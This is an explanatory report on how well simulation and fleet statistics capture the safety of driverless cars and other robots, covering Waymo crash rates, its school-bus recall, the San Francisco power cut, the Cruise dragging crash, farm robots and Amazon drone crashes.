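Waymo's cars drove about 50 million driverless miles in that period, so they had 1.28 such crashes per million miles. Collision Repair Mag gives the human rate for the same cities and years as 4.06. Waymo's rate is 68% lower, with an exact 95% confidence interval of 60% to 76% based on the count of 64 crashes. That interval doesn't account for mistakes in sorting the crashes. But Waymo would have needed about 203 reportable crashes to match the human rate, more than three times the number the researchers counted.

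Waymo's own comparison with human drivers covered 271.3 million driverless miles by June 2026. Waymo reports 82% fewer crashes with any injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The published figures imply three crashes with a serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. The uncertainty interval for the 95% reduction is about 85% to 99%. Fatal crashes are still too rare to compare, because human drivers would have had only about three over that distance, at a rate of one per 100 million miles.

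The total also combines many versions of the software. Waymo had logged 170.7 million miles by December 2025, so more than a third of the June total came from the following six months. A fault that appears in one release and lasts two months would barely change the average.

### Objections to the comparison

Streetsblog USA (2026) argues that human drivers are far too low a standard. The human average includes people who are drunk, drowsy or looking at their phones. Waymo cannot calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because nobody records how many miles they drive.

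Waymo raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for an estimated 32% of injury crashes that are not reported to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74% instead of 82%. Waymo also weights the human rate towards the areas where its cars drive most, but it can't adjust for time of day because the mileage data are annual averages. The IIHS study is a useful check on these choices, although it relies on the same crash reports and on mileage figures that Waymo provides voluntarily.

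IIHS considers the federal data inadequate for monitoring a large expansion of driverless cars, and The Drive treats those limitations as the main lesson of the study. The researchers counted 50 reportable crashes involving Cruise, a former competitor of Waymo, but could not calculate a crash rate without Cruise's mileage.

Crash rates also miss some kinds of harm by design. Waymo's comparison leaves out any crash in which nothing touched the Waymo, even if its driving contributed. A car that blocks a junction, or passes a school bus as children get off, adds nothing to the count unless it hits something.

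### Differences between cities

The two sources disagree about where Waymo's advantage is largest.

| City | Reportable crashes, compared with human drivers (IIHS, to 2024) | Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo (to June 2026) | Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | Reduction in injury crashes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 76% fewer | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| Los Angeles | 71% fewer | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
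| San Francisco | 35% fewer | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Austin | 4% more (small sample) | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | not studied | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

San Francisco has the smallest reduction of the first three cities in one column and the largest in another. Streetsblog USA suggests that the 35% figure may reflect inconsistency about which crashes count as reportable. The sources also cover different periods and kinds of crash, and Waymo adjusts the human crash rate for where its cars drive.

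Waymo's reductions vary between cities mainly because the human rates do. Waymo's injury rate in its worst city is 1.7 times the rate in its best, while the human rates differ by a factor of 3.4. Applying San Francisco's 90% reduction to Phoenix would predict 0.19 injury crashes per million miles, but the actual rate is 0.56, almost three times as high. Applying Phoenix's 71% reduction to San Francisco would give an estimate almost three times the actual rate.

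A simulated estimate has the same problem when a company enters a new city. The chance of a crash in a given situation may stay the same, but the engineer needs new figures for how often each situation occurs there. Some situations may also be new. None of the five cities gets much snow, so neither Waymo's record nor the human drivers' record provides evidence about driving in it.

### Why fleet rates don't validate a simulator

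Waymo's simulations and its fleet record both show a safety benefit. In simulated replays of 16 conflicts from fatal crashes in Chandler, Waymo's software reduced serious-injury risk by 93% compared with what happened in the original crashes. The fleet has had 95% fewer serious crashes than would be expected from average driving. The similarity of these figures doesn't confirm the simulator, because they have different baselines and cover different conflicts. The replays began with another road user's dangerous move, whereas the fleet's record also reflects conflicts that Waymo's cars started or avoided by slowing down early.

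A simulator could also give the correct overall crash rate while being too optimistic about rear-end crashes and too pessimistic about crashes at junctions. The fleet's rate of injury crashes between vehicles at junctions was 96% lower than that of human drivers, but its rate of rear-end injury crashes was only 48% lower. Rear-end crashes made up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes. Other drivers probably caused most of them, since in the IIHS study Waymo's cars ran into the back of other vehicles 91% less often than human drivers did.

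To test a simulator against a fleet, engineers would have to record its prediction for each type of crash, for one software version in one city, before the cars started operating there. Even then, the test would at first expose only large errors. Waymo's rate in Atlanta implies about seven injury crashes in 8.6 million miles, which is consistent with any prediction from about 3 to 14.

### Waymo and school buses

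American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped for a bus and then drove on while the lights were still flashing. Waymo explained the cause in the recall report it filed that December, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

A long-standing feature kept the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. It caused no known trouble until a 20 August release changed how the software predicted other road users' behavior. With the new predictions, the software sometimes classified a car stopped for a school bus as an obstruction to the bus or another priority vehicle. The feature then moved the car out of the way, past the bus's stop arm.

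Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past a stopped school bus. Engineers found the cause in October. NHTSA opened its investigation, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), that same month after media reports. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. It knew of 12 police citations and no collisions.

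To catch the fault, a test of the August release would have had to combine the new prediction software with the old feature and a stopped bus, and keep running while the car waited. It would also have had to count failures other than collisions, since none of these cars hit anyone. Waymo's filing does not describe the tests run before the August release, so outsiders can't tell whether they left out this scenario or included it but didn't reproduce the fault.

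The violations continued after the update. Education Week (2026) reported in January that the Austin school district had documented 23 incidents and wanted Waymo to stop offering rides while children were travelling to and from school. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) describes one Austin case in which the car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing the street.

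At least one later incident had a different cause. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus picking up students. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent Waymo's remote assistance service the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A worker in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo.

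The car had stopped correctly, so a simulation of its software alone would probably have shown nothing wrong. To find this failure, engineers would also have to simulate the remote worker, including the pictures the worker sees and a measured rate of wrong answers. They could estimate that rate simply by showing workers a few hundred recorded scenes, a third of them with a school bus, and timing and checking the replies. If workers answer wrongly once in 200 questions, they would make about three mistakes in 600 scenes.

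On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, a formal review of whether a recall has worked, covering 2,895 vehicles. It reported that most of the incidents it had identified in its first investigation happened after the November 2025 update. Waymo replied that it had greatly improved its cars' behaviour around school buses and had "received no citations since March", as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports.

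Most of the incidents came after the update, so it did not end the violations, but they may still have become rarer. If there were 40 incidents in the two months before the update and 60 in the ten months after it, most would have come afterwards even though the monthly rate fell by 70%. NHTSA keeps the real total confidential, and nobody has published how many stopped school buses the cars encountered.

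Waymo's reply is also weaker evidence than it may seem. Police don't issue a citation for every violation, and the first known case in the recall filing did not lead to one. The period since March also included the summer holiday, when few school buses run. The number of violations per 1,000 stopped buses, counted from the cars' own recordings, would be better evidence than either figure.

In June 2026, Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after some of them drove past ramp closures into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). As with the school buses, a simulation would need a rule to check in addition to collisions, because a car can drive into an empty construction site without hitting anything.

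### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 130,000 customers in San Francisco and left many traffic lights dark. Waymo's cars stopped at junctions across the city, some long enough to hold up traffic, and the company suspended its service.

Waymo explained a few days later that its software treats a dark signal as a four-way stop, and that its cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. But a car sometimes asked a remote worker to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and with so many signals out, the requests came in faster than staff could answer them. The company said it had introduced these checks when its fleet was smaller, and that it would give the cars information about power cuts so they could proceed with less help.

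A little arithmetic shows how suddenly such a system can fail. Suppose 20 workers each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so that together they can answer 40 a minute. On a normal evening, 10 requests a minute arrive and hardly any car waits. In a power cut, 60 a minute arrive, and the backlog after $t$ minutes is

$$B(t) = (60-40)\,t .$$

After half an hour, 600 requests are waiting, and a car that sends a new one will wait 15 minutes for an answer. (The figures are invented, and they ignore repeated requests from cars that have already waited too long, which would make matters worse.)

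A simulation of one car at one dark junction would have shown the car stopping, sending a request, getting a reply and driving on. Repeating the test, even with a perfectly accurate twin, would never have shown the backlog, because it occurs only when many cars share the same staff. The test would have had to include the whole fleet, the remote workers and a power cut covering much of the city.

The power cut also exposes a flaw in a common way of adding up risk, which assumes that each car fails independently. If each of 1,000 cars independently had a one-in-1,000 chance of being stuck at a given moment, one car would be stuck on average, and the chance of 20 at once would be negligible. When all the cars depend on the same power grid and workers, they can get stuck together. The average number of stuck cars over a year might be nearly the same in both cases, but traffic can get around one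 stopped car far more easily than around hundreds.

### The Cruise crash of October 2023

On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise taxi in the next lane. The taxi braked but hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over with her underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7 mph. She survived with serious injuries.

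Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles the following month. Its cars were programmed to pull out of traffic after some kinds of collision, which is sensible after a minor scrape. In this case the software wrongly classified the impact as a side collision, so the car moved instead of staying still. As in the school-bus fault, a reasonable rule caused harm because another part of the software misclassified the situation.

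A simulation would need to include a first collision between two other road users that throws a person towards the car to show this failure. It would also have to continue after the car's own impact, with the person partly hidden from the sensors. A replay that stopped at the first contact, as the replays of Waymo's takeovers did, would have ended before the dragging began. The simulation would also need a more detailed model of the person than a solid box on the ground, since a box may bounce clear of the car.

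Cruise estimated that without a software change, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at the higher frequency, a company would need to drive about 30 million miles to have a 95% chance of seeing one, so engineers could not have relied on road testing to find this fault. They could have found it in a generated scenario, but only if someone had included pedestrians knocked into the scene by a collision, which a search over walking speeds and starting positions would never produce.

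### Farm robots, a carpet and two drones

Public records are much thinner for robots other than cars, and many come from manufacturers. Burro makes wheeled robots that carry and tow loads on farms. Vibhor Sood, a co-founder, recalls in The Robot Report's *Building robots for unpredictable, infrastructure-free environments* (2026) that the company gave a successful demonstration in 2018 and thought it understood the problem. It then had to deal with unreliable GPS under the leaves, rows of plants that looked different at dawn and midday, and temperatures from below freezing to 49°C. Workers did not change their habits to suit the machine. In *Simulation Didn't Teach us This* (2026), Sood gives sensor interference and changing greenhouses as examples of conditions that no simulation had predicted.

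Sood concludes that simulation alone can't solve such environments. But in a press release a month before the first of those articles, Burro (2026) quoted him praising Isaac Sim for turning more than a million hours of field data into a "proving ground" for a new robot. The two statements are consistent if the simulator mostly reproduces conditions that the robots had already met outdoors. Engineers would then use field experience to decide what to simulate, and could test each new version in those conditions without waiting for them to recur, as they would have to with November rain.

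Both claims also come from someone selling robots with long field experience, and the Robot Report article gives no count of failures. Burro's *Built for the Jobs Your Current Automation Can’t Touch* reports a fleet of more than 750 robots, over a million hours of data and more than 200,000 autonomous miles. The miles and hours suggest an average speed of about 0.2 miles per hour, so the robots probably spent most of the recorded hours standing still or under human control. Any future accident rate for these robots would therefore look very different per hour than per mile.

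A smaller case comes from the company Fauna, whose robot can get up from the floor by itself. Merel, who works there, told Manufacturing Dive that a policy had mostly worked on various floors until the robot reached an office with a thickly textured, high-friction carpet, which interfered with getting up and moving around. The company then bought a range of carpets to find out which caused the most trouble. Engineers usually worry about slippery floors. To reveal this problem, a test would have had to include friction above the normal range, and probably the texture as well, because a robot's foot can catch on carpet loops in a way that a single friction coefficient does not describe.

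In December 2024, two of Amazon's MK30 delivery drones crashed in light rain within minutes of each other at a test site in Pendleton, Oregon. Nobody was hurt. According to US crash investigators' records, the crashes were caused by false readings from the lidar that measured height above the ground. The flight software treated the drones as landed and cut power to the propellers while the drones were still more than 50 metres up. A recent software update had made the sensor more prone to such errors in rain.

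An earlier Amazon drone had switches that closed when it touched the ground, and the MK30 did not. Amazon objected to the inference that the switches would have prevented the crashes. That inference is a counterfactual claim about a single event, and it depends on how the software would have combined the two signals. If the software had required both signals before cutting power, the open switches would have kept the propellers turning. If either signal had been enough, the drones would have fallen anyway.

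Engineers could test this by running the updated software in a twin that models how rain affects the lidar. A twin that gave the flight software the drone's true height, or that height with ordinary random noise added, would never have made the software cut power in the air. Ordinary noise was also no substitute for the real sensor's flaws in the depth-camera experiment. The two drones fell on the same day for the same reason, so a second drone of the same type would not have protected against the fault.

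### Surprises that testing prevented

Incident reports record only what testing missed. If engineers find a fault in simulation and fix it before release, no reporter or regulator hears about it. Let $F$ be the number of serious faults in a product before testing and $c$ the share that testing catches. The number that reach the public is

$$S = F(1-c).$$

Five publicly known incidents that testing didn't foresee could mean that there were 10 faults and testing caught half of them, or that there were 500 and testing caught 99%. A list of incidents, however long, isn't enough to tell which. It also can't show that simulation was the weak point, because track tests and supervised driving may have missed the same faults.

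Companies could estimate $c$ from records that they rarely publish. Suppose one team looks for faults in simulation and another looks for them on a test track, without seeing each other's results. The simulation team finds 40 faults, the track team finds 30, and 24 faults are on both lists. Simulation therefore caught 24 of the track team's 30, or 80%. If it catches the same share of all faults, there are about 40/0.8 = 50 in total. Together the teams have found 46, so about four remain undiscovered.

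This method, which biologists use to count fish in a lake, assumes that faults hard to find in simulation are no harder than others to find on the track. The incidents in San Francisco and Austin suggest that some faults are hard to find in both. Neither a simulated car nor a real one on a closed track would reveal a shortage of remote staff during a citywide power cut. Faults of that kind would be missing from both lists, so the true total would be higher than 50 and the share that simulation catches would be lower than 80%.
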